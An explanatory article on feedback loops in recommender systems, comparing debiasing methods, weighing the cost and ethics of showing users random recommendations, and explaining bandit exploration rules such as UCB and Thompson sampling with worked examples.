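In 2026, Kuaishou's *ConAlign* compared several of these methods on the same basic model, matrix factorisation. It also included InterD, a 2022 method that distils from two teachers, one of them *AutoDebias*. The comparison used half of Yahoo's random ratings for training, about ten times as many as Chen and colleagues used. The scores below are averages of each user's AUC.

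| Method | Yahoo R3, random test | Yahoo R3, ordinary test | KuaiRand, random test | Training time on Yahoo R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, ordinary data only | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.562 | 53 s |
| Twin models | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.542 | 126 s |
| Distillation | 0.661 | 0.643 | 0.601 | 248 s |
| AutoDebias | 0.668 | 0.634 | 0.596 | 4,561 s |
| InterD | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.625 | 10,592 s |
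| ConAlign | 0.684 | 0.654 | 0.637 | 123 s |

On KuaiRand, the twin models did worse than a model with no correction. The older methods that did better on random data, distillation and *AutoDebias*, lost accuracy on ordinary data. That matters to a company because almost all its recommendations are ordinary ones. *AutoDebias* also took 87 times as long to train as plain matrix factorisation.

*ConAlign* also uses twin networks but makes one depend on the other. A large network trains on ordinary data. A small one trains on random data and takes the large network's last internal layer as input, so it doesn't have to learn what users and videos are like from a few random showings. A penalty pulls the small network's internal layer towards the large network's, but only for records that the large network predicts better. On Yahoo's songs, removing the penalty hardly changed the score on random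 data (0.683 against 0.684) but lowered the score on ordinary data from 0.654 to 0.629. The gain on random data therefore seems to come from using the large network's layer, while the penalty mainly protects accuracy on ordinary data.

Kuaishou now inserts random videos permanently and tested the method live on 10% of its users. Daily active users rose by 0.069%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.13%, and the number of categories in which a user showed interest rose by 0.097%. Watch time did not change significantly. The effects are tiny, although small percentages matter to a service of this size. The test also does not separate the effect of the random data from the effect of the new design.

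### Weighting by propensity

The main rival approach leaves recommendations alone and reweights the ordinary log. If q(u, i) is the propensity for user u and item i, the loss is

L = (1 / |U||I|) × Σ error(u, i) / q(u, i), summed over logged pairs

A pair enters the log with probability q and, if logged, gets a weight of 1/q. Its average weight is therefore 1, the same as if the log covered every pair.

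In the horror film example, the propensities are 0.9 for fans and 0.1 for other users. Dividing by them turns the 405 fans who enjoyed the film into 450 and the 5 other users who did into 50, so the estimate falls from 82% to the true 50% (500 in 1,000). The correction depends heavily on a few people, because each of those 5 users counts ten times.

The correction also requires accurate propensities. A service that randomises its choices can log the propensities, but researchers working with old data usually have to estimate them. In the comparisons by Yuan, Liu and Chen and their colleagues, the propensity depends only on the reaction, and the formula divides the frequency of likes in the ordinary log by their frequency in unbiased data. The correction therefore still needs a small random sample.

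With Yahoo's figures, the formula weights every dislike about seven times as heavily as every like, regardless of user or song. This corrects the overall level of the predictions but does little to improve their order. Yuan and colleagues found that it greatly improved the predicted probabilities, but the AUC fell from about 0.68 to 0.62.

A more elaborate version, the doubly robust method, first guesses the error for every pair and then uses the weighted log to correct the guesses:

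L = (1 / |U||I|) × Σ [ê(u, i) + o(u, i) × (error(u, i) − ê(u, i)) / q(u, i)], summed over all pairs

Here ê is the guessed error, and o is 1 if the log contains the pair and 0 otherwise. The result is unbiased if either the guessed errors or the propensities are accurate, but both can be wrong at once. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) credits this family of methods with superior performance and calls randomised data very expensive. On KuaiRand's random test in the *ConAlign* comparison, however, propensity weighting scored 0.542 and the doubly robust method 0.466, which is worse than random guessing. The uncorrected model scored 0.562.

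### Adjusting for the recommender's own predictions

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) argue that a service can correct for its feedback loop using probabilities it already knows. In their model of the loop, past ratings can affect new recommendations only through the recommender's predictions. So among cases with the same predictions, what the system happened to show tells us nothing further about past ratings, and it is enough to weight each rating by

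1 / P(item shown | predictions at the time)

The service wrote the rule that turns predictions into recommendations, so it can calculate this probability without modelling its users. The method is called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL).

The simplest form assumes that the system could have recommended any set of items to any users at any time. That fails as soon as a service refuses to recommend the same film twice. CAFL replaces this assumption with three weaker ones:

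- Recommending one item does not affect ratings of other items, or by other users, in the same round.
- A user's reaction to an item stays the same over time.
- Every pair of user and item had a nonzero chance of appearing in at least one round.

Suppose the system recommends one of N possible pairs in each round and never repeats one. A rating from round s then gets this weight in round t:

W = N / (N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t) / (N − s + 1) × 1/P]

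The term t − s compensates for the later rounds, in which the pair could not appear again. If the system picks uniformly from the remaining pairs, P is 1 / (N − s + 1) and every weight equals N, so the correction disappears, as it should.

The argument also assumes that nothing outside the loop influences both the recommendations and the reactions. If editors promote a film the week it wins an award, adjusting for the recommender's predictions will not remove the effect of the award. The assumption that reactions stay constant also rules out changing tastes, although Krauth and colleagues suggest modeling how tastes change.

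They tested CAFL only in simulations. In two of them, one based on Chaney and colleagues' platform and the other on MovieLens ratings, CAFL predicted a random set of ratings better than the same recommender without the correction. A model trained on randomly chosen pairs still did better than CAFL in most cases. CAFL made recommendations less alike across users in the MovieLens simulation. In the other, both CAFL and training on random data made them more alike, so a feedback loop can sometimes make recommendations more varied across users.

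In a third simulation, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier correction. But the simulated recommender picked items outside users' top 100 unusually often. It was only ten times as likely to pick any given item from a user's top 100 as any given item from the other 900, so about 47% of its recommendations came from outside the top 100.

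### When the recommender hardly ever varies

Yuan and colleagues conclude that propensity weighting does not apply to an ad system like theirs, because the ads that should get the largest weights never appear in the log. CAFL has the same limit, since its third assumption requires that the system could have shown every item.

Item B got one click in its first 20 showings and then disappeared. Suppose every user had an equal chance of seeing it during those early rounds. CAFL's assumptions then hold, and its estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the service could start again many times. However, reweighting removes only systematic distortion, not chance error. In this log, all 20 reactions get the same weight, so B's estimated click rate stays at 5%.

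A little randomness makes weighting possible, but rarely shown items get very large weights. Suppose a recommender shows its top item 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly from 1,000 others. Each of those has a propensity of one in a million, so a click on one counts a million times. A log of ten million showings would contain about ten showings of each. All the data on these items would come from about 10,000 random showings, and weighting corrects how much each showing counts without adding more data. Engineers often cap such weights to stop a few records from dominating (Bonner and Vasile used a limit of 10 for one method), but a cap brings back some of the bias.

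Analysts can also fit a model that predicts which items the system shows to which users, and the model may give every pair a probability above zero. But if the real system is deterministic, it shows two apparently similar users different items because it detected some difference between them. The estimated propensities treat that difference as chance, even though it may be a difference in the tastes that the analysts want to measure.

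### Random data in the test set

Most evidence that researchers can do without random data comes from tests on random data. *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* (2024) introduces KD-Debias, which trains on ordinary data alone, but its experiments use 5% of the random ratings to choose the method's settings and 90% to test it. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) trains its method on KuaiRand's ordinary logs, then tunes and tests it on the random showings. In the *ConAlign* comparison, KD-Debias slightly outperformed plain matrix factorisation on the random tests for Yahoo and KuaiRand but did worse on Coat, scoring 0.596 against 0.665.

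Testing on random data is sensible, because a model can score well on an ordinary test set by reproducing the old recommender's choices. *AutoDebias* came last of the nine methods in that comparison on Yahoo's ordinary ratings and third on the random ones. A company with no random data could train KD-Debias or CAFL, but it couldn't reliably use its own logs to choose settings or check whether the correction had worked. It would have to run A/B tests on its users instead.

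## What random recommendations cost the people who receive them

Even researchers who train without random data usually test on it, so some people have to receive recommendations that no one chose for them. The average cost depends on how many slots the service randomises and how much worse a random item does than a chosen one:

cost = s × (r_chosen − r_random)

where s is the share of slots that the service fills at random, and r_chosen and r_random are the average rewards from the two kinds of item. Suppose users click on 10% of chosen items and 2% of random ones, and 1% of slots are random. The overall click rate falls by 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 percentage points, from 10% to 9.92%, so the service loses 0.8% of its clicks.

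Zhang and colleagues found that Kuaishou users watched an average of 34% of a video the recommender chose and 13% of a random one. With these averages, the formula shows that making 1% of slots random would lower the average share watched by about 0.6%, from 34% to 33.8%. The true figure for the whole feed could differ, because the data covers only videos in the random pool, and the comparison leaves out about half of the users, who had too few ordinary recommendations across different categories.

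The formula also assumes that the item in one slot doesn't affect how people respond to the others. The service loses less than the formula predicts if someone who dislikes a random video watches the next one for longer, and more if they close the app. To find out which happens, a service has to compare people who get random items with people who don't, not just random items with chosen ones.

### Who bears the cost

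A service can lose 0.8% of its clicks either by filling 1% of everyone's slots at random or by filling every slot at random for 1% of its users. Over 100 showings, the first policy gives each person one random item and reduces their clicks by 0.08 on average. The second doesn't affect 99 people in 100, but the remaining person clicks twice instead of ten times.

Spreading random items thinly across many people probably does less harm in total than giving the same number to a small group, because each extra random item a person sees seems likely to do more harm than the one before. One dull video in 100 is easy to ignore, but someone who finds nothing worth watching for a week may cancel. When researchers need to follow people through long spells of random recommendations, a service can still limit the harm by choosing a new group every few days.

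A lottery at least gives everyone the same chance of being in the unlucky group, but a system that chooses where to explore may not. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) shows why with two groups of users and one untested item. Suppose the item's true click rate is 2%, while the best alternative has a click rate of 6% in group A and 10% in group B. Each test lowers the expected click rate by 4 percentage points in group A and 8 in group B, so the policy that loses the fewest clicks tests the item only on group A. Group B benefits from the results without losing any clicks.

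Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, any policy that minimises total loss in the long run leaves at least one group with no benefit from sharing data with the others. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that if others explore enough, a free rider who can see their results can keep their own total loss below a fixed limit, however long the process runs.

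As a fairer rule, Baek and Farias propose maximising

Σ log(gain of group g), summed over all groups

where a group's gain is how much less it loses than it would if it had to learn alone. The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so the rule never leaves a group with nothing. They tested it on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between people. The rule balanced the gains across groups defined by race and age, and total losses rose only slightly.

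Uniform draws also burden some users more than others. At Kuaishou, the heaviest users received the largest number of random videos. A person whose tastes the recommender knows well also loses more from each random item than someone whose recommendations were already poor.

### How much randomness people tolerate

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. Participants could save films to a shortlist, and a panel showed five recommendations based on what they had saved. The researchers replaced between zero and five of these recommendations with random films, and afterwards asked people about their experience. They explain in Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* that they used random films rather than a cleverer way to explore because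 they wanted to measure the worst harm exploration could do.

One or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people rated the recommendations. These ratings dropped sharply when the list included more random films. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) describes the same results as a significant loss of perceived quality once more than 60% of the list was random.

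People also interacted with the panel much less when it contained many random films. The amount of data therefore grows more slowly than the number of random slots. The data is also harder to interpret, because a missing click is weak evidence about any one film if the person has given up on the whole panel.

The finding is fairly reassuring for services that randomise 1% of slots, since it comes from randomising one slot in five, which is twenty times as many. But participants used the service only once and had no subscription to cancel, while users of a real app may receive random items for months. In a sample of Kuaishou users from *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a study of unwanted recommendations, the median person watched 4,623 videos in a month. If 1% of those were random, that person would get about 46 random videos.

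One or two random films could still have done harm, even though the study found no significant effect. If the participants were split evenly between the six versions, each version had about 100 people. A comparison of two groups that size would miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation more than half the time.

Some people may tolerate less novelty than others. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define exploration saturation as the point where further exploration stops helping a user:

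d(average U at exploration level E) / dE ≤ 0

where E measures how novel or varied the recommendations are and U how useful they are to that user. The researchers ran four recommenders on old records from MovieLens and Last.fm, and sorted the resulting lists by how varied they were. Their main measure of usefulness was the hit rate, the share of lists that contained the item the user chose next. With matrix factorisation on Last.fm, the hit rate fell steadily as lists became more varied. On MovieLens, it mostly levelled off early. Users with short histories reached saturation sooner, so Ayiku and colleagues warn that giving everyone the same amount of novelty may be unfair to them.

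This is weak evidence about tolerance, because no one in the data saw these lists. The hit rate measures how well a list predicts what people did without it, so a list of welcome surprises would score zero. The result for short histories could also come from the method, which puts a user's saturation point at the first step where more variety doesn't increase the hit rate. A user with few records will often have no hits at either of two neighbouring levels, and the method counts that as saturation. Newcomers may plausibly tolerate less, since they have had few good recommendations to set against the bad ones, but showing this would take an experiment.

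### Random titles on streaming services

Chen and Hegde (2025), in *Where to Explore*, tried to limit the effect on viewers by putting random titles where few people would miss the usual ones. For each row of the homepage of a streaming service with over 100 million monthly users, they measured how many sessions reached it and how much of the page's engagement it produced. They picked a position that about 10% of sessions reached and that produced about 1% of engagement, so the direct loss would be about 1% even if nobody played anything there.

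They placed a row called "Something Completely Different" at that position and filled it with titles drawn uniformly at random from a filtered pool. A second group of users got random titles in the personalised "Recommended for You" row. Chen and Hegde set the number of these titles to also account for about 1% of engagement. For example, if the row produced 20% of engagement, they would make 5% of its positions random. They inserted the titles at random points and lengthened the row to fit, which moved personalised titles further along without removing any. A control group saw no random titles.

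A later experiment used data from the random row to suggest titles for the rest of the homepage. The intervals below are calculated from the reported effects and p-values.

| Change tested | Effect on engagement | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random row | +0.28% | 0.062 | −0.01% to +0.57% |
| Random titles in the personalised row | −0.13% | 0.431 | −0.45% to +0.19% |
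| Suggestions based on the random row's data | +0.94% | below 0.001 | at least +0.38% at the lower end |

Neither way of showing random titles had a significant effect on engagement. The separate row probably did little or no harm, but inserting random titles among the personalised ones could have reduced engagement by almost half a percent, which is a lot for a service of this size. Chen and Hegde compared each version only with the control group, but the two versions differ from each other by 0.41 percentage points. That is about 2.6 standard errors if the three groups were the same size, or 1.8 if the control group was much larger. This is some evidence that a separate row is better than inserting the titles.

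The random recommendations did little harm partly because of which titles and users were included. The pool contained only titles that the service judged good quality and suitable for random display, so drawing from the whole catalogue would probably have done more harm. The only users who saw the row had already scrolled past everything above it, which Chen and Hegde take as a sign that they were ready for something new. Their reactions may not show how they would respond when they open the app knowing what they want, or how users in the other 90% of sessions would respond.

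In the later experiment, the researchers looked at people who had watched title A and then watched title B from the random row. If enough of them engaged with B, the system began suggesting B to others who had watched A. This raised engagement by 0.94%. But the control group had no extra source of suggestions, so the test doesn't show that random data works better than the same method with ordinary data. Chen and Hegde also enlarged the dataset with behaviour from the rest of the page, so some of it was not random. If the gain comes from the random row, users across the homepage benefit from data that only the people who scrolled to that row supplied.

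Zielnicki and colleagues simulated the effect of random recommendations on Netflix. The company's recommender already varies some of its choices in order to learn, and they used this randomness to separate the effect of recommending a title from the title's own appeal. Their model covers about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025. They estimate that if Netflix picked every recommendation uniformly at random from its roughly 7,000 available titles, the chance that a user watches something on a given day would fall by 16%. Ranking titles by popularity instead would lower it by 12%. Random recommendations would make viewing only slightly more diverse, lowering the Gini coefficient by 0.7%.

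Estimates from the same model may explain why random titles do so badly. A user who gets a recommendation for a title is far more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. Only 6.8% of that difference comes from the boost a recommendation would give any title with any user, and a random draw keeps only this part. Another 51.3% arises because the recommender picks users already inclined to watch the title, and the remaining 41.9% because it picks users who are swayed more than most by the recommendation.

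The 16% may be too low, because the model assumes people would trust random recommendations as much as the current ones. Zielnicki and colleagues think trust would probably fall. They checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix recommended certain categories more often than usual, and its predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with the results. But those changes were no larger than in Netflix's routine tests. The estimate also can't simply be scaled down to 0.16% for a homepage with 1% random titles, because in Schnabel and colleagues' experiment the first random items did much less harm than later ones.

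### Harm that clicks do not show

An average can hide rare but serious harm. If one in 1,000 of Kuaishou's 1.19 million random showings had badly upset the viewer, there would have been about 1,200 such cases, with almost no effect on average watch time. Some of those viewers might have watched to the end, so their watch time would not have shown that they were upset.

Services therefore filter the pool before drawing from it at random, as Kuaishou did and as Chen and Hegde did. YouTube's engineers ruled out blind random exploration for one of their recommenders, partly because it would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations. A general filter still misses items that are unsuitable only for certain people, such as a cocktail video for someone who has stopped drinking. A normal recommender might have learned not to show it to them, but a uniform draw ignores everything the service knows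 about the user.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* uses a more direct sign of harm, the reports that Kuaishou users file against videos. A service could compare how often people report random videos and videos its recommender chose. But reports are rare, and many people who dislike a video just swipe past it.

Random items can also make people trust the rest of the list less. Kim tested two ways of presenting random items. The participants were 94 online workers, who each chose a film twice. One interface had two lists of recommendations in which 40% of the films were random but not labelled as such. The other had a purely personalised list and a separate list labelled as random. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 4.

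| | Random films hidden | Random films labelled |
|---|---|---|
| "This recommender system can be trusted" | 2.94 | 3.17 |
| "Overall, I am satisfied with this system" | 3.01 | 3.30 |
| Interactions with random films | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| Interactions with recommended films | 3.78 | 3.88 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Some participants noticed the hidden films, and one complained that "the recommendations looked like random". People were about equally happy with the film they chose, whichever interface they used.

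The labels may not explain the whole improvement. The main list in the labelled version contained no random films, so people may have just liked the better recommendations. To isolate the effect of the labels, Kim would have had to label the random films inside a mixed list. Kim also excluded participants who gave their chosen film a score of 2 or lower, which removed some of the most disappointed people. Still, the experiment suggests that a service can get people to react to random items without disguising them.

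### Randomising without telling users

Kuaishou didn't tell users about its random videos, and Gao and colleagues present this as a strength of the data. A person who knows that an item is random may dismiss it, or look at it more closely out of curiosity. Either way, they would react differently than if the same item were an ordinary recommendation.

University researchers normally need ethical review and informed consent to experiment on people, but companies that run their own tests usually don't, according to *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*. Companies tend to rely on their terms of service instead. The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* criticises LinkedIn for doing this when it experimented for five years on 20 million users of its "People You May Know" feature. By the Hastings Center's count, users would have had to read 46 pages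 of legal text to learn that the company might experiment on them.

A 2015 post from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center defends company experiments. It describes an "A/B illusion", in which people object when a company tests a change on some users, yet accept it when the company imposes the same untested change on everyone. A service can replace its recommender for everyone without asking them, and users may be worse off than if it had tried the new one on a few of them first.

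That argument works best when nobody knows which version is better. A service expects random recommendations to be worse than its usual ones, which is why it keeps them to a small share. The people who receive them will probably lose out so that the service can collect data that mostly benefits the company and other users. The best defence is that the loss is small, which is much easier to argue for one random video in 100 than for a week of random recommendations.

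Asking for consent would also change the data. If only curious people agree, comparisons between items remain fair within that group but may not hold for anyone else. A notice with an option to turn off random items would probably lose fewer people than asking them to opt in. A clearly labelled row also tells users that the items are random, but only those who scroll far enough will see it.

Another option is to let users choose when to see less familiar recommendations. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender with a switch that fills about two-thirds of the list with films from less familiar categories. In a test with 300 simulated users, between 38% and 73% preferred the list with the switch on, depending on its length and on how much viewing history the system had. A language model simulated the users, so the result is weak evidence of how many real people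 would turn the switch on.

Consent becomes harder still when a system experiments continuously and selects its experiments automatically. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, warn that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to such systems. A person can agree to a 17-day trial with a fixed pool of videos, but it is less clear what they would be agreeing to if the experiment kept changing.

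### Engagement as a measure of harm

Most of these estimates count clicks, plays or watch time, but people often engage with things they would rather not see. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) looks for this by showing young adults a mock feed of eight posts and recording which ones they engage with. Participants also divide a budget of coins between types of content to show how much of each they want to see. The researchers count a gap between the two measures when someone engages with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none.

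If a recommender earns some of its clicks from videos that people regret watching, the difference in clicks between chosen and random items overstates what users lose. A random documentary, for example, may replace a video that the person would have watched and regretted. The difference can also understate the loss, since someone may watch a random video to the end and still feel that the app wasted their time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that even several kinds of behaviour together cannot establish how satisfied a user is, and proposes asking users, "Are you satisfied with this video?"

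Defenders of engagement measures can reply that surveys reach few people. Because the questionnaires interrupt viewing, they appear after only about 0.5% of video views. If 1% of videos were random and the service surveyed all videos at the same rate, only one view in 20,000 would be both random and surveyed. Many people who see a questionnaire don't answer it. The team behind POPROX, a research platform that sends out personalised news, values surveys because they can reach readers who seldom click. But *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports that very few people answered the platform's short weekly questionnaire.

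Clicks can also be informative. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users of an AI research assistant rated fewer than 2% of its reports with a thumbs up or down, but clicked links in at least 15% of the reports from one of its tools. People who clicked a link were more likely to come back than people who gave a thumbs up. That supports using clicks as a measure, although coming back is itself a form of engagement and doesn't prove that the reports were useful.

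Some services train a model to predict survey answers from behaviour. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) uses such predictions to count satisfied daily users when it measures the long-run gains from exploration. The predictions are less suited to estimating how much random items lower satisfaction, because the model learns mostly from reactions to items the recommender chose and may be least reliable for random ones.

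A service could get a better estimate by surveying people much more often after random items than after ordinary ones. With 1,000 answers about each kind of item, it could usually detect a difference of about six percentage points in the share of satisfied viewers. It would also have to track how many people in each group stopped using the app, because those who leave no longer answer surveys.

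## Exploring where the system is uncertain, and whether it pays back

A uniform draw gives an item that has already failed 10,000 times the same chance as one that nobody has seen. A service could learn more from the same number of dull recommendations by exploring mainly where it knows least, as bandits do. A bandit is a learner that chooses one option at a time, sees only that option's reward, and balances learning about the options against choosing the one that looks best so far. (The name comes from a gambler trying to find out which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pays best.) Bandits lie between uniform random choice and full reinforcement learning because they adapt to results but ignore how a recommendation may change what the user does later.

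### Three rules, tried on items A and B

Items A and B have true click rates of 10% and 12%. So far, A has 100 clicks in 1,000 showings and B has only one in 20, so a system that always shows the item with the higher observed click rate has stopped showing B.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest rule that avoids this. With probability ε the system picks an item uniformly at random, and otherwise it shows the item with the highest average so far. If ε is 0.1, B fills the slot on 5% of page views. B needs about 50 more showings at its true rate to catch up with A, since six more clicks would bring it to 7 in 70. That takes about 1,000 page views. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, B would get only one page view in 100,000, so the same 50 showings would take five million.

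An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's average and shows the item with the highest total. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use

score = average + √(2 ln f / n), with f = 1 + t (ln t)²

where n is the number of times the system has shown the item and t is the number of rounds so far. After 1,020 showings, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + 1.04 = 1.09. The system therefore shows B, and goes on showing it for roughly 1,300 page views in a row if people click at its true rate. That is generous. If B's true rate were 5%, the system would still show it about 540 more times before returning to A, and lose about 27 clicks. Engineers can make the bonus smaller. At Pinterest, an image-sharing service, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, use α / √(1 + β × showings),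 where α sets the size of the bonus and β how fast it shrinks.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each item's click rate, draws one value from each distribution, and shows the item with the highest draw. For clicks, the usual distribution is Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + showings without a click). A's distribution is Beta(101, 901), which is narrow and centered near 10%. B's is Beta(2, 20), which has a mean of 9% but is so wide that B wins about 36% of the draws. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the better item wins more often. If each item had been shown 1,000 times and clicked at its true rate, B would win about 92% of the time.

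| Rule | A's score | B's score | Chance that B fills the next slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.25 | 1.09 | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | a draw, on average 0.10 | a draw, on average 0.09 | about 36% |

The choice of rule also affects whether analysts can reweight the logged data later. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling give every item a nonzero propensity that the service can record or calculate, which makes reweighting possible. UCB shows one item with certainty at any given moment, so its propensities are all 1 or 0, as they are without exploration. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) uses data from an exploration module at Netflix to separate a title's own appeal from how well the recommender places it.

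Thompson sampling depends heavily on the starting distribution it gives a new item. The usual choice, Beta(1, 1), treats every click rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so a new item beats item A in about 90% of draws. Large services update in batches, often hours apart, and the new item keeps that 90% chance until the next update. The problem would hardly matter if the system updated after every click. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) choose the starting distribution so that a new item beats the current best one with a set probability, such as 3%. Against item A, a new item would then start as if it had received about five clicks in 100 showings.

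They tested the method for 20 days on game thumbnails at Roblox, a gaming platform. Their measure of successful plays rose by up to 0.20%, and the number of showings they classed as regretted fell by 21%. Some of the gain may have come from keeping every thumbnail's history, which the old system discarded whenever a new thumbnail arrived. The cautious starting point also has a drawback, because B's unlucky first 20 showings would leave it with about 3% of page views instead of 36%.

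### Uncertainty in a neural network

Counting clicks item by item ignores what the system knows about the user and about similar items. A neural linear bandit uses that knowledge. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* tests one at Google, on a short-video service with billions of users. The service's ranking network takes in the features of a user and a video, and its last layer condenses them into a list of 128 numbers, φ. An ordinary network multiplies these numbers by fixed weights β to get a score. The bandit treats the weights as uncertain and fits them with Bayesian linear regression, so each score has a normal distribution:

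mean = φᵀβ

variance = σ² φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ, with Σ = cI + Σ φφᵀ summed over all logged examples

Here σ² sets the overall amount of exploration, and c is a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The system draws a score for each candidate video from this distribution and ranks the videos by those scores.

The variance is large when the log contains few examples like the one being scored. Suppose φ had two entries, one for cooking videos and one for pottery videos, and the log held 10,000 cooking examples and 100 pottery examples. The variance for pottery would be 100 times as large as for cooking, so pottery scores would spread ten times as widely around their mean, and a pottery video would more often land near the top of the list by chance.

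The engineers kept the existing network's predictions as the means and added only the variance. The system updates the matrix with every batch of training data but inverts it only once per training run. To set σ², they trained five versions of the model and matched the bandit's uncertainty to the disagreement among them. The bandit's uncertainty was higher for newer videos (a rank correlation of −0.35 with age) and for less popular ones (−0.26 with popularity), but no higher for inactive users than for active ones.

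The method treats the 128 numbers as correct, so if the network wrongly places a new kind of video among familiar flops, the variance will be small and the system will seldom explore it. A bandit that ranks videos also cannot explore anything that earlier stages have filtered out. At Google, the bandit chooses among hundreds of candidates from a catalogue of billions. Gudmundsson and colleagues checked where new items dropped out at Pinterest. On the page of related images, new items reached the ranking stage about as often as old ones but then mostly ranked too low to appear. In search, most new items dropped out before ranking.

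### Whether bandits stop the loop

All three rules give B further chances, which addresses feedback caused by missing evidence but not feedback caused by recommendations changing people's tastes. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user whose interest in an item shifts slightly each time the system shows it, in one direction after a click and in the other after no click. With 100 items and five slots, both UCB and Thompson sampling quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with repetition. Random recommendations did not narrow, but they still pushed the user's interests towards extremes, much more slowly.

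*Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) extends this model. It defines a feedback loop as a user's interests moving ever further from where they began, and proves that random noise in those interests does not stop the loop once the system has settled on a fixed set of items. In the paper's simulations, Thompson sampling mostly settled after about 1,900 steps and epsilon-greedy never did, but interests kept growing under both.

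A loop does stop growing if people sometimes lose interest for outside reasons. If each step has a probability q of resetting an interest completely, the formula for its expected ceiling is

average change per step × (1/q − 1)

The average change in the simulations is 0.005, so a 1% chance of a reset gives a ceiling of about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click in the model.

These results depend on both models' assumption that an interest the system keeps feeding grows without limit unless something resets it. Neither study tests this assumption, and real viewers get bored. The simulations still show that exploration does not protect against changing tastes. A bandit can accurately measure what someone clicks on and keep recommending it as their tastes change. Jiang and colleagues even found that adding a little randomness to a recommender with perfect knowledge made interests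 drift faster, because it helped the system find the items that users could come to like most.

In simulations, a steady supply of new items slowed the drift. UCB, which tries every new item before repeating an old one, needed fewer new items than Thompson sampling to stop the drift. But in the run where new items arrived fastest, five arrived at every step, enough to fill all five slots on the page. UCB would then show only items the user had never seen and never use what it had learned.

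### Exploration that users do for free

Some exploration may cost the service nothing, because users do it themselves. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, model users who know things about their own needs that the platform does not, such as which part of town they want a hotel in. Each user picks the item with the highest value of

s + θ

where s is the platform's score for the item and θ is the user's private preference for it. Someone who has to be near the convention centre will book a hotel there despite its poor score, and the platform learns about that hotel without steering anyone towards it.

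Regret measures performance as the total value that users lose by not getting their best option. If users are varied enough and their feedback is unbiased, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, even when the platform only reports average scores. No exploration strategy can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

Unbiased feedback is a hard condition to meet, however, because the users who choose an item are not a random sample. Suppose a platform has 100 items of similar quality, and each user has a 2% chance of loving any given item, which raises its value to them by one point. Users who choose a lower-ranked item always love it, so its average rating is a full point above its quality. The top-ranked item also attracts everyone who loves none of the 100, so its average is only 0.13 points above its quality. The best item can therefore lose the top rank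 to a worse one. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of users, and standard versions of UCB and Thompson sampling don't help, because their scores converge on the same misleading averages.

Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking users how an item compared with their expectations instead of how good it was. This would remove the bias in their model, but it does not work for a service that learns from clicks. In their simulation of 2,000 users and 500 items, matrix factorisation gave the best recommendations when they trained it on randomly assigned items, and did barely better than no recommendations when they trained it on the choices users made under perfect recommendations.

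Their users can also see the whole inventory, as Schmit and Riquelme point out. On a page with one slot, no one can choose B unless they search for it. Free exploration is therefore more plausible in a hotel search than in a video feed that plays one clip after another. A service can encourage it by making new items easy to find, as Netflix does with its "Recently Added" row.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

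Suppose a service tests a bandit by letting it explore for 5% of its users. Those users see the poor recommendations that exploration produces. When exploration finds a good item like B, their clicks on it enter the shared training data, and the system starts recommending B to everyone, including the control group. The test therefore measures the harm from poor recommendations but misses much of the benefit, because both groups receive it. According to *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ordinary tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement or a negative one.

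The Google researchers therefore split the catalogue as well as the users. They randomly assign, say, 5% of users and 5% of videos to each group, and users see only videos from their own group. All of a creator's videos usually go to the same group. The two shares have to match because if 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get too few extra showings to change much.

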